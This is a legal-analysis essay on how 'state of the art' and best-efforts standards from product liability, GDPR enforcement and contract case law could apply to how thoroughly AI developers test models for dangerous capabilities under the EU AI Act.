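The words "generally recognized" may make California's rule less strict than the European one, under which a single accessible publication can defeat the defence even if most experts reject its findings. A developer in California could argue that one university paper on an unusual prompting technique was not yet prevailing knowledge. That argument would weaken as other groups repeated the result.

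Panelli also considered a manufacturer whose own tests contradict other scientists' findings. It might reasonably decide that no warning was necessary and so defeat a negligence claim, but under strict liability it has "no such leeway" if the scientific community knew of the danger. So a developer that recorded 15 successes could not rely on its own result if outside research pointed to 80, even if it had run the test honestly. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the two kinds of claim often differed little in practice, since both depend on what the manufacturer knew or should have known. He would also have barred state-of-the-art evidence where a manufacturer actually knew of the danger. On that approach, a laboratory that had measured 80 successes with a secret method could not defend itself by showing that outsiders had measured only 15.

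Failure-to-warn law is poorly suited to some AI harms. A warning lets users decide whether to take a risk, but if a criminal uses a model to hack a hospital and a patient dies, the patient never used the model. A warning that the model is good at hacking might also attract criminals to it. The patient's family would do better to argue that the design was defective because it lacked safeguards. California courts judge a design either by what ordinary consumers expect or by weighing its risks against its benefits. Justice Broussard, concurring with Justice Panelli, added that state-of-the-art evidence may be irrelevant to a claim based only on consumer expectations.

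### Feasible, though not yet customary

In design cases, "state of the art" often refers to what a manufacturer could have built. The phrase appeals to defendants, and the law professor Terry, in *State of the Art Evidence*, describes it as a slogan in the industry's campaign against strict liability. If the phrase meant only what manufacturers usually do, they could set their own standard by all doing the same thing.

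The Texas Supreme Court rejected that meaning in a case about a fishing boat. In May 1973 Samuel Bailey's boat hit a submerged stump and threw him into the water, where its propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor when the driver falls out. Racing boats had used home-made versions for about thirty years. The inventor George Horton had applied for a patent on a simple commercial model in January 1973 but kept the idea to himself until he obtained the patent in 1974. The seller's witnesses testified that nobody could buy a kill switch when it sold the boat, and the jury found no defect.

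Justice McGee held in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980) that the jury was entitled to hear this evidence. He distinguished custom from the state of the art, which he defined as the "technological environment" when the manufacturer made the product, including scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and the practical difficulties of putting an idea to use. The more feasible a safer design was, the more readily a jury may find the actual design defective. Proof that a design matched the state of the art is evidence for the jury to weigh, not a defence.

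Under this definition, allowing ten attempts per task was feasible even if no leading developer allowed more than one, because it requires no new invention and may cost little. A technique that takes months to adapt to a large model may not have been feasible, even if a paper had described it. Horton's secrecy helped the seller, which suggests that a rival's secret elicitation method would count for little against a developer without access to it. The EU Code's definition does not mention cost, so a developer arguing that cost matters under the European standard would find better support in the Code's recital on proportionality.

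A dissenting justice in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* argued that the court should have asked what was feasible for the manufacturer, not whether a retailer had difficulty buying a kill switch. If kill switches were unavailable only because manufacturers had not adopted them, admitting evidence of their unavailability would let manufacturers set their own standards for liability. The objection also applies to AI developers, because they write much of their own testing software. A company should not be able to call a tool infeasible merely because it never assigned anyone to build it.

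### No liability for a bad test alone

In most states, a claim against an AI developer based only on bad testing would fail, even if the model had injured someone. Mildred Valentine received silicone breast implants in 1975 and later sued the manufacturer over lupus, an autoimmune disease. The first jury rejected her strict liability claims, including failure to warn, and a second found that the manufacturer had not been negligent in designing or making the implants. Nine of the twelve jurors on the second jury did think that it had tested or inspected them negligently, but only eight thought that this had caused her injury, one short of the nine votes needed.

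The trial judge entered judgment for the manufacturer, and a California appeals court agreed. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, Justice Reardon (1999) reasoned that testing matters only because it leads a manufacturer to change the product or warn about it. If the design, manufacture and warnings were all adequate, failing to test could not have hurt anyone. Valentine's lawyers replied that long-term tests would have produced knowledge that nobody yet had. Reardon refused to base liability on "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done".

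The prevailing view is that a maker has no separate duty to test. Bexis (2010), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, began a list of rulings that take this view, which has since grown to more than 130. The list is one-sided because it includes only such rulings, but it covers many states and several high courts. Some of the same decisions treat poor testing as evidence on other questions. Massachusetts's highest court, for example, considered it relevant to whether a product's design, manufacture or warnings were defective, and a federal court in a pelvic mesh case thought it might also be relevant to punitive damages.

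*Borel* and *Valentine* can be reconciled. Borel's family won because the manufacturers gave no warning, and the duty to test helped establish what they should have known. A developer that tests carelessly is therefore treated as knowing what a careful test would have revealed, but a plaintiff still has to prove what the test would have shown.

For an AI model, the proof has three steps:

- A proper test would have revealed the dangerous ability.
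- The developer, knowing of it, should have added safeguards, given a warning or held the model back.
- That precaution would have prevented the injury.

Valentine failed at the first step because nobody could go back and run a study lasting decades. This step should be easier with AI. If the developer has kept the model, an expert can give it ten attempts per task and count the successes, as long as the expert uses only methods available at the time. The developer's own policy may settle the second step, as in the earlier example, where the developer had promised strict safeguards for any model that completed more than half of the tasks. The third step may be the hardest, because the criminal might have got round the safeguards or used a competitor's model, and success on test tasks does not prove that the model made the difference in a real attack.

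As under the European directive, a careless test of a harmless model gives nobody a product liability claim.

### Whether an AI model is a product

These rules apply most directly to products, which American courts have traditionally thought of as physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Her preliminary ruling let the case continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

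The dangers that capability tests look for could fall on either side of that distinction. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen resembles the mushroom guide, and a developer would say that the complaint concerns ideas. A model that breaks into a hospital's network by itself is more like a machine. Missing safeguards could count as a defect in the system in either case, but the argument is easier to make in the second.

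If a court decided that a model was not a product, the injured person could still sue for negligence. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey conclude that developers may greatly increase their exposure to liability if they neglect industry-leading practices such as rigorous safety testing. They also find considerable uncertainty about how courts will treat harm caused by people who misuse a model.

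The law professor Gabriel Weil is more doubtful about negligence. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts tend to ask whether a developer omitted a specific reasonable precaution, and seldom whether it should have built or released the system at all. A developer could therefore test as well as anyone knows how, release a model that is still dangerous, and owe no damages. Weil proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable, as people who blast with explosives are. Developers would then be in roughly the same position as the asbestos companies after *Beshada*. They would have a strong financial reason to test, but having tested well would not be a defence.

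## The view that recognised good practice sets the level: data security enforcement

Data protection regulators compare a company's security mainly with published guidance that competent organisations already follow. A company will struggle to defend leaving out a well-known precaution, but it probably faces little risk for missing a new technique in a research paper. Data security law resembles the AI Act more closely than product liability does. The main data security provision uses the words "state of the art", and regulators can impose fines without waiting for an injured person to sue.

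### Article 32 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Britain kept almost the same text after leaving the EU. *Article 32 Security of processing* requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep security suited to the risk. It applies to controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and to processors, which handle the data for them. Both must take into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people.

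The state of the art is therefore one factor among several. A tennis club with a list of phone numbers does not need the best security on the market, but a hospital may need something close to it. The AI rules leave less room for this balancing, because neither Article 55 of the AI Act nor the Code's elicitation rule lists cost as a factor.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has interpreted the phrase in guidelines on a neighbouring article that uses the same words. Its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) describe the state of the art as a "dynamic concept" that cannot be fixed at one point in time. Controllers must keep up with the technology available on the market. A company that doesn't can break the law without changing anything, because a measure that was once adequate may stop being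 so. The guidelines apply the same idea to organisational measures such as staff training, because poor organisation can undermine good technology. Cost, which includes staff time, may justify choosing a cheaper measure that also works, but it doesn't justify leaving people's data unprotected.

If the same reading applied to elicitation, a developer could not design a good set of tests one year and reuse it unchanged for its next three models.

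### Three levels of technology

German law distinguishes three levels of technical progress, which come from a 1978 ruling of the Federal Constitutional Court on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023), in *State of the art*, apply them to computer security. Their guide comes from TeleTrusT, a German IT security association, in cooperation with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The levels, from lowest to highest, are:

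- The generally accepted rules of technology, which are proven measures that experts widely recognise and that written standards often describe.
- The state of the art, which is the best-performing security available on the market for the legal purpose in question.
- The state of science and technology, which includes promising methods that nobody has yet tested in practice.

A measure usually starts as research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and turns into an accepted rule as it spreads. If experts lose confidence in it, companies should stop using it. The guide's reviewers answer simple questions about how widely experts recognise a measure and how well it has worked in practice, with reasons for each answer. The average score determines the measure's position. Bartels and colleagues find it fairly easy to tell when a method leaves the research stage, but hard to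 separate the state of the art from the accepted rules. The legal researcher Schmitz argues that the three levels can also be used to interpret EU law.

The Code's three levels only partly match the German ones. Its "best practice" resembles the German accepted rules, except that leading developers, rather than experts in general, decide what is accepted. Its "state of the art" sits between best practice and "more innovative" methods, which suggests the German middle level. But it also includes the forefront of research, and untested research belongs at the top of the German scale.

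The middle level still seems the better match, because otherwise the Code's phrase "more innovative" would have little left to cover. The German test of market availability needs adapting, though, since researchers usually share elicitation techniques through papers and free software rather than selling them. The closest equivalent to reaching the market is release in a form that another team can run. On that reading, a university group's method would count as state of the art once the group had published working code for large models, but a paper reporting the idea on a small model would not be enough.

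Article 8 of the AI Act uses a milder phrase. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to meet the Act's requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The EU's Medical Device Regulation uses the same phrase. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, explains that it means what people currently accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. That is close to the lowest German level. Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged", so one can argue that lawmakers wanted a higher standard for the most advanced models. A developer could reply that the word "standardised" in the same article implies accepted practice.

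### What a court examines after a breach

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which also decided the product liability case against Britain, decided *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* in 2023. According to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), it was the first judgment specifically on those requirements. In July 2019, the media reported that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman, VB, claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that her data might be misused, or even that she might be blackmailed or kidnapped. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice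 how to interpret the GDPR.

The Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", which means managing the risk of breaches rather than eliminating it. Controllers are also expected to be able to show that their measures were appropriate, which would be impossible if a breach automatically proved them inadequate.

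National courts must nevertheless look closely at what the controller did. They first identify the risks of a breach, including how likely and how serious it would be, and then decide whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the costs and the other factors in Article 32. The controller has some discretion, but the court must look beyond how the controller intended to comply and examine the measures themselves, how the controller applied them, and what effect they had in practice.

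The controller bears the burden of proof, even when a victim sues for compensation. The Court thought this would encourage controllers to do everything in their power to prevent breaches, and that the right to compensation would lose much of its value if victims had to prove that the security was poor. A favourable expert report does not settle the matter, and a court does not always need one. For example, a recent review by an independent public authority may make an expert report unnecessary.

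The tax agency also argued that it was not liable for the acts of criminals. The Court replied that a controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage, for instance because its failings did not cause it. Finally, the Court accepted that fear of misuse can count as damage if the fear is well founded in the circumstances.

If courts took the same approach to Article 55, discovering a dangerous ability after release would not prove that the developer had tested badly. But the developer could not defend itself merely by producing a good testing policy. If the policy required ten attempts per task but a software fault ended most runs after the first attempt, the court would have to judge the testing actually carried out.

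### What regulators have fined companies for

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million in March 2025 over a ransomware attack in August 2022. Advanced supplies the National Health Service, and WSGR Data Advisor's *UK Regulator Issues Three Million GBP Monetary Penalty* (2025) notes that this was the ICO's first fine against a processor under the UK GDPR. Slaughter and May's *ICO ransomware fine cut from £6m to £3.07m for NHS SaaS provider* describes the gaps in Advanced's security. Multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, protected 95% of the company's records, but one of its public-facing systems lacked it. Advanced also did not scan adequately for security flaws, which the ICO and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommend doing at least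 monthly. There was no evidence that it had fixed a well-known flaw called ZeroLogon on the affected server, although the NCSC and the American standards agency NIST had both issued warnings. The ICO pointed to "industry wide standards", of the kind found in ISO 27002 and the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme.

In October the ICO imposed a much larger fine, of £14m, on the outsourcing company Capita (*Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people*, 2025). The ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* gives the timeline. A malicious file reached an employee's computer at 07:52 on 22 March 2023, and Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert eight minutes later. By 12:21 the attacker controlled a powerful administrator account. Capita's security team isolated the computer about 58 hours after the attacker got in.

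Capita had not divided its administrator accounts into tiers, so an intruder who took over one could move through much of the network. Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements* (2025) reports that penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system, had found this weakness at least three times before the attack. According to Slaughter and May, the ICO relied on what it called "clear longstanding guidance" from Microsoft and the NCSC. Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO issues a £14 million fine for poor data security* says the ICO also cited ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security.

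The ICO's *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc* (2026) describes a more extreme case. An intruder entered the water company's network through a phishing email in September 2020, lay dormant until May 2022, and then moved from machine to machine. The company began to investigate in July 2022 because its computers were running badly. Data on about 634,000 people appeared on the dark web. The company had given accounts too much access, monitored its systems too little, kept obsolete software and managed known vulnerabilities poorly. For the first two failings, the ICO cited the NCSC's guidance on preventing lateral movement and on device security. Slaughter and May's *Cyber updates for your radar* (2026) adds that the company's detection software covered only 5% of its IT estate. The fine was £963,900, after a 40% reduction for an early admission and settlement.

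France's regulator, the CNIL, took a similar approach in January 2026, when it fined two telecoms companies, Free Mobile and Free, €27 million and €15 million respectively. An intruder had reached data on about 24 million subscriber contracts. The CNIL objected to weak authentication for staff connecting remotely and to ineffective detection of unusual activity. The fines also covered other breaches of the GDPR.

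The regulator did not have to identify the most advanced security research in any of these cases. The South Staffordshire notice quotes Article 32, including its reference to the state of the art, and then goes straight to the four failings. teiss' *ICO fines South Staffordshire £963,900 over significant data protection failures* quotes an ICO director calling the missing steps "established, widely understood and effective controls". Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) considers it impossible to describe the state of the art in general and conclusive terms, and refers companies to existing standards and to models that have worked in practice.

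This method is fair to companies, which can read the guidance before an attack happens. It also becomes stricter over time, because regulators expect companies to learn from earlier fines. Slaughter and May advise that multi-factor authentication "should now be considered essential" after several cases in which companies lacked it. In *Fine of nearly £1m issued against South Staffordshire Plc* (2026), the ICO turned that company's failings into questions for others, such as whether they regularly scan for vulnerabilities. But the fines mostly show what is clearly inadequate, so a company that already follows the standard advice learns little from them about how much more it should do.

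### When a whole industry lags

The main objection to judging companies by accepted practice comes from an American case about tugboats. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had received radio forecasts of the storm and taken shelter, but the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radio receivers.

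In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable even though he thought tug companies had no general custom of supplying radio receivers. Hand wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts must make the final decision. A suitable receiver was cheap and fairly reliable. In the German terms, it was already state of the art but not yet an accepted rule. The trial judge had found that coastal tugs almost universally used radio, so the owner might also have lost under a test of common practice.

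Data protection regulators judge recognised good practice by what independent experts advise as well as by what companies do. If the NCSC recommends a precaution that most companies neglect, their neglect is no excuse.

That answers Hand's objection only if the experts keep their guidance current. TeleTrusT plans to publish a new edition of *"State of the art" in IT security* every two years and make smaller revisions in between. Two years may be tolerable for password policies, but it spans several generations of AI models. In principle, the EDPB's duty to follow the technology covers the time between editions, since a company cannot wait for new guidance if better protection is already on sale. However, the fines described above all concerned measures that had been familiar for years.

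### Applying the approach to elicitation

A regulator using this method on AI testing would need published guidance to cite. The Code is the obvious starting point, and a signatory that left out one of the Code's listed elicitation techniques without good reason would be in a weak position. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test, and suggests that it may shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard. But the Code doesn't specify how many attempts to allow or how long to spend on prompts.

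Other organisations have published more practical advice. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, issued guidelines on elicitation that distinguish failures testers could fix, such as refusals or faulty tools, from failures that reflect the model's real limits. Britain's AI Security Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025. Like the NCSC, the institute is a government body with technical experts and no power to impose fines, so its advice would probably carry the most weight. The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers fund, has also written about capability assessments, though guidance from the industry is more open to Hand's objection. All of this guidance is much newer than the standards in the ICO's cases, and a developer could argue that expert opinion has not yet settled.

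That argument would be weak for the simplest techniques. Researchers have reported success rates over repeated attempts since at least 2021, so a developer that gave its model only one attempt at each hacking task would probably fail this standard, even if its rivals did the same. The developer would be safer ignoring a university method that was a few months old and not yet adopted in any guidance. Under European product liability law, however, the publication of that method would count against the developer.

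Partial compliance might not protect a developer. Advanced had protected 95% of its records with multi-factor authentication, and the ICO still fined it over the system it had missed. A developer that removed refusals before its cyberattack tests but forgot to do so before its biological weapons tests could face the same criticism.

The small number of developers makes it harder to identify recognised practice. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. NCSC guidance, by contrast, draws on the experience of thousands of organisations. With about a dozen competitors, accepted practice may depend on a few testing teams, all under commercial pressure to release quickly, and one reluctant company could argue that a demanding method was not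 yet "accepted". The Code avoids part of this problem because it does not use best practice to set the level for elicitation.

The AI Office could also learn things that the providers don't know about one another. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and justify their choice of methods if the AI Office asks. They may also give it their elicitation techniques to show that their results are reproducible. The AI Office might discover that one company's method finds five times as many successful attacks as another's. It could not reveal a trade secret, but it could publish a general minimum, such as a number of attempts or a computing budget, based on what it had learned. The chairs asked the AI Office to issue guidance as the technology develops, and worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

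Until such minimums exist, the method works best against a developer that skipped a standard technique. If a developer used every standard technique but gave each one too little time, the AI Office would need to examine the tests in the concrete detail that the Court of Justice required in the Bulgarian case, and perhaps run better tests itself.

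## The view that effort is judged against a comparable firm: best efforts in contract law

Contract courts judge a promise to try hard by what a diligent company in the same position would have done if it wanted the result. The company that made the promise need not succeed or ruin itself trying. Applied to testing, this view would compare the developer that allowed one attempt per task with a company of similar means that really wanted to know how well its model could hack. That company would almost certainly not have stopped after one attempt if nine more cost little.

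### What an efforts clause promises

In contract law, trying to keep a promise is normally not enough. Thau (2021), in *Is This Really the Best We Can Do?*, describes a builder who agreed to put up a building on a plot that turned out to be quicksand. No building could stand there, but in 1874 Minnesota's Supreme Court still held the builder in breach, and remarked that he could have made a more qualified promise.

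An efforts clause is a qualified promise. Companies tend to promise results for things they control and efforts for things that depend on other people or outside events. For example, a drug company can promise to apply for a licence, but not that the regulator will grant it. The clause also saves negotiating time, because the parties leave a court to decide what steps were necessary if there is a dispute. Some courts have refused to enforce such clauses where the contract gave no objective way to measure the effort, though most enforce them.

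An efforts clause creates an obligation of conduct, as Article 55 of the EU AI Act appears to. This kind of obligation suits elicitation because testers control their prompts, tools and working hours but cannot guarantee that they have found everything a model can do.

### The English scale

English judges rank the common phrases by how much effort they require, with "best endeavours" at the top. This ranking of "best endeavours" goes back to *Sheffield District Railway v Great Central Railway* (1911), in which a large railway company had promised its best endeavours to develop traffic on a smaller company's line. The tribunal held that the words did not mean "second-best endeavours". The larger company had to leave no stone unturned, but it did not have to incur unreasonable costs.

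Later judges specified whose conduct sets the standard. In *IBM v Rockware Glass* (1980), a buyer of land had promised to use its best endeavours to obtain planning permission, but gave up when the local council refused. The Court of Appeal asked what a prudent and determined owner who wanted the permission would have done in its own interests. That could include appealing to the government.

*Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007) concerned the weaker standard of "reasonable endeavours". One chemical company had sold a business to another, and both had to use reasonable endeavours to persuade an energy supplier to accept the buyer as its new customer. The judge thought that "reasonable endeavours" probably requires a party to take only one reasonable course, whereas "best endeavours" probably requires all of them, and that "all reasonable endeavours" probably means the same as "best endeavours". The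 judge also said that if a contract names particular steps, the party must take them even when they hurt its commercial interests.

On this scale, a developer that owed reasonable endeavours could perhaps choose between more attempts, a debugging program and further training. One that owed best endeavours would have to try all three, unless it had good reason to think that one was hopeless or far too expensive. The point about named steps would also matter to signatories of the EU Code, which lists several elicitation techniques as examples.

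*Jet2 v Blackpool Airport* (2012) shows that a duty to use best endeavours can require a party to lose money. In 2005 the airport agreed to use its best endeavours to promote the airline's low-cost services for 15 years. For about four years it handled Jet2's early and late flights outside its normal opening hours. In October 2010, when it was losing money, it gave the airline a week's notice that it would stop. The Court of Appeal held by two to one that this was a breach. The majority reasoned that a low-cost airline depends on early and late flights, and that the airport could not refuse them simply because they made a loss. Lord Justice Moore-Bick accepted that a party may sometimes consider its own finances, depending on the contract. If it had become clear that Jet2 could never run a profitable service from Blackpool, the airport would not have had to keep losing money on it. Lord Justice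 Lewison dissented because he found no criterion in the contract for deciding how long the airport had to stay open.

A duty to elicit a model's abilities has a clearer aim than a duty to "promote" an airline, but it also leaves open how much effort is required. A court may know what the testers were trying to find out and still be unable to tell how many attempts are enough.

### American courts that treat the phrases alike

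American business lawyers also believe that these phrases require different levels of effort. A committee of the American Bar Association ranks five of them, from "best efforts", which it takes to mean doing essentially everything in a party's power, down to "good faith efforts". Thau surveyed the reported cases, concentrating on New York and Delaware because of their importance in company law, and found that most courts do not recognise such a ranking. They use "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" interchangeably, and courts in both states have tended to treat "commercially reasonable efforts" the same way.

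Judges disagree more about how demanding this single standard is. In Thau's account, a minority require only the good faith that every contract requires, others require diligence, and many require all reasonable efforts, but none requires every conceivable effort. Thau thinks the courts are wrong to merge the phrases, since lawyers who spend hours arguing over "best" and "reasonable" presumably intend a difference.

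A few courts do treat "best efforts" as a stricter standard than "reasonable efforts." In *Krinsky v. Long Beach Wings* (2002), a California appeals court read the phrase as requiring more than usual or merely reasonable efforts. But *California Pines v. Pedotti* (2012), from the same state, is closer to the majority view and requires the diligence of a reasonable person in comparable circumstances. In most American courts, then, the word "best" would make little difference to a developer that had promised "best efforts" in testing, and the dispute would be about what the developer had actually done.

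### How much loss a company must accept

In the best-known American case, the brewer Falstaff bought the Ballantine brands in 1972, agreed to pay the seller a royalty on sales, and promised its best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales. Falstaff lost more than $20 million on the brands in about three years. A new owner then took control of Falstaff, cut Ballantine's advertising from about $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed distribution centres. Falstaff's finances improved, but Ballantine's sales collapsed.

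In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corp.* (1979), a federal appeals court held Falstaff in breach. Judge Friendly agreed that Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself and could "give reasonable consideration to its own interests", as quoted by Thau, but it could not pursue profit without any regard for Ballantine's sales. The seller's trustee only had to show that Falstaff had not cared whether sales fell, not which steps it should have taken. Falstaff then had to show that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster.

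So a company that promises best efforts must accept some loss, and perhaps a considerable one. A leading AI developer could not plausibly say that ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would threaten its finances. It might have a better argument about delay if another month of testing meant releasing its model after a competitor's. Falstaff's example suggests that a court would let the developer consider that disadvantage, but not treat the launch date as the only thing that mattered.

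### Similar companies, or the company's own priority projects

In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, decided in January 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court explained two ways to judge a company's effort. An "outward-facing" clause compares the company with others in its industry that make similar products. An "inward-facing" clause compares the company's effort on one product with its usual effort on its own similar products. Justice LeGrow (2026) observed that an inward-facing clause usually favours the company, which has to match only its own normal practice. The clause becomes much stricter if the company leads its industry and the comparison is with its priority products.

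The case began when Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached certain milestones, most of them approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). J&J agreed to pursue the approvals with "commercially reasonable efforts", which the contract defined as J&J's usual practice for "priority medical device products" of similar commercial potential at a similar stage. Only one of J&J's products fitted that description, an orthopaedic robot called Velys.

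J&J treated Auris's main robot, iPlatform, very differently from Velys. Within days of the purchase, it set iPlatform against a robot from its own joint venture, Verb, in a contest of seven difficult operations. More than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to patch up an early prototype for the contest. iPlatform won, but J&J then decided to combine the two robots and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the team, although it had predicted a year's delay in its own documents. It also dropped the plan to seek approval for simple operations first, a plan it had followed with Velys. Later it replaced the staff bonuses for reaching the milestones and told employees that the milestones were cancelled. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the finance chief replied that the figures improved after accounting for what would happen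 to the milestone payments.

After a trial, Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled in *Fortis Advisors v. Johnson & Johnson* (2024) that J&J had broken its promise, and awarded Auris's former shareholders more than $1 billion, including damages for fraud over a separate milestone. On appeal, J&J relied on ten factors the contract allowed it to consider, such as safety, competition and expected profit. The Supreme Court said these factors let J&J choose between reasonable routes to the milestones, but not sacrifice the milestones to other business aims. The contract also expressly barred J&J from basing decisions on the cost of the milestone payments.

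Both courts did accept J&J's effort on another Auris robot, Monarch, as reasonable though flawed, because the company had been trying to reach the milestone. Monarch needed approval for treating lung tissue, and a patient had died in a study of the device it would use. J&J spent time trying to persuade the FDA that a new clinical trial was unnecessary. The FDA disagreed, and J&J missed the deadline.

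The Supreme Court also reversed the award for iPlatform's first milestone. The contract required a particular type of FDA approval, and the FDA had stopped offering it for a first approval of such a robot. The trial judge had implied a duty to seek a different type, but the Supreme Court thought that experienced companies could have foreseen the problem and written such a duty into the contract themselves. Selendy Gay (2026), the shareholders' law firm, puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

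### The European Commission against AstraZeneca

In August 2020, before anyone knew whether its COVID-19 vaccine would work, AstraZeneca signed a contract with the European Commission to use its "best reasonable efforts" to make and deliver 300 million doses. The European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020) defined these as the efforts that a company of similar size, infrastructure and resources would make at the same stage. The definition also required the company to consider the urgent need to end the pandemic, as well as efficacy and safety.

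Two other terms became important. AstraZeneca had to use its best reasonable efforts to make the vaccine within the EU. The European Commission and the company had agreed to count British factories as in the EU for this purpose. AstraZeneca also guaranteed that it had no obligations that conflicted with the contract, but its British subsidiary had agreed to give Britain priority.

In January 2021 AstraZeneca announced that it would miss the delivery schedule, and by the end of March it had supplied only about 30 million doses. The Commission went to court in Brussels. According to the broadcaster DW, AstraZeneca's lawyer argued that the company had never promised the full volume, only its best reasonable efforts to supply it. The Commission's lawyer called a six-month delay "obviously a failure" and argued that the company should have used its British factories for the EU as well. Ursula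 von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had earlier said that the phrase applied only while nobody knew whether the company could develop a vaccine, and that this period was over.

The contract was under Belgian law, where an obligation of conduct is called an obligation of means. JD Supra's *Best Reasonable Efforts to end a global pandemic* explains that a customer who relies on an obligation of means must prove that the other side did not act as a prudent and diligent person would have in the same circumstances. The judge accepted that AstraZeneca owed only an obligation of means for its deliveries, so the missed schedule did not in itself put the company in breach.

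She nevertheless found a serious breach, because AstraZeneca had reserved Oxford Biomedica, a British factory listed in the contract, for Britain. The factory's yield was twice that of the other sites. In passages that the European Commission chose and translated for its *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021), the judge reasoned that a normally diligent and prudent drug company in a health crisis would not have deliberately denied the EU everything from its most productive site while other sites were struggling. She also found that giving Britain priority had apparently broken the guarantee about conflicting obligations.

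On 18 June 2021 the judge ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses in three instalments by 27 September, or pay €10 for each missing dose. The Commission had asked for 90 million by the end of June. Both sides claimed victory. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2021), AstraZeneca pointed out that the court had rejected a demand for 300 million doses by the end of September and had found that the EU had no right of priority over other customers. The order was also easy to obey, because the more than 40 million doses the company had delivered since March counted towards the 50 million. AstraZeneca supplied the rest by the end of June and paid no penalty.

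The case is a weak precedent. Maier-Lohmann (2021), in *EU v. AstraZeneca*, notes that the judge ruled provisionally in urgent proceedings, and that her ruling did not bind the court due to examine the full dispute. That court never ruled, because the parties settled in September 2021 (European Commission, *Daily News 03 / 09 / 2021*, 2021). AstraZeneca agreed to deliver the remaining 200 million doses. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* on the settlement, a "firm commitment" to deliver them, with rebates for late doses, replaced the obligation to use best reasonable efforts.

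### What a court would look for in a developer's tests

Most of the companies that lost these cases had done something specific that a company trying to succeed would not have done. AstraZeneca kept its best factory for another customer, and Blackpool Airport closed when its airline needed it open. A complaint that a developer "could have tried harder" would be weak. It would be much stronger if the developer had a debugging program that doubled the model's success rate but left it out of the hacking test.

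Courts also look at motive, and J&J's was similar to an AI developer's. J&J stood to save hundreds of millions of dollars if its robot missed the milestones, much as a developer saves the cost of strict safeguards if its model scores low. Managers who limited testers to one attempt because they feared a higher result would be in much the same position as the J&J executives who counted the unpaid milestones as a benefit. The ruling on Monarch protects a developer that made an honest mistake. Testers who spent their time on better prompts would still have made a reasonable effort even if further training later turned out to work better, provided they had been trying to find the model's limits.

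The reversed part of the J&J award suggests that the contract's wording matters too. If a developer promised a customer only that it would run one named test, a court might well refuse to make the developer run a better one, even after researchers had lost confidence in the named test.

### Launch scores compared with danger tests

For almost every large developer, the effort behind its danger tests can be compared with the effort behind its own launch scores. When a company launches a model, it usually publishes the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that let customers compare models. It wants these scores to be high, so it has every reason to draw out the model's best performance.

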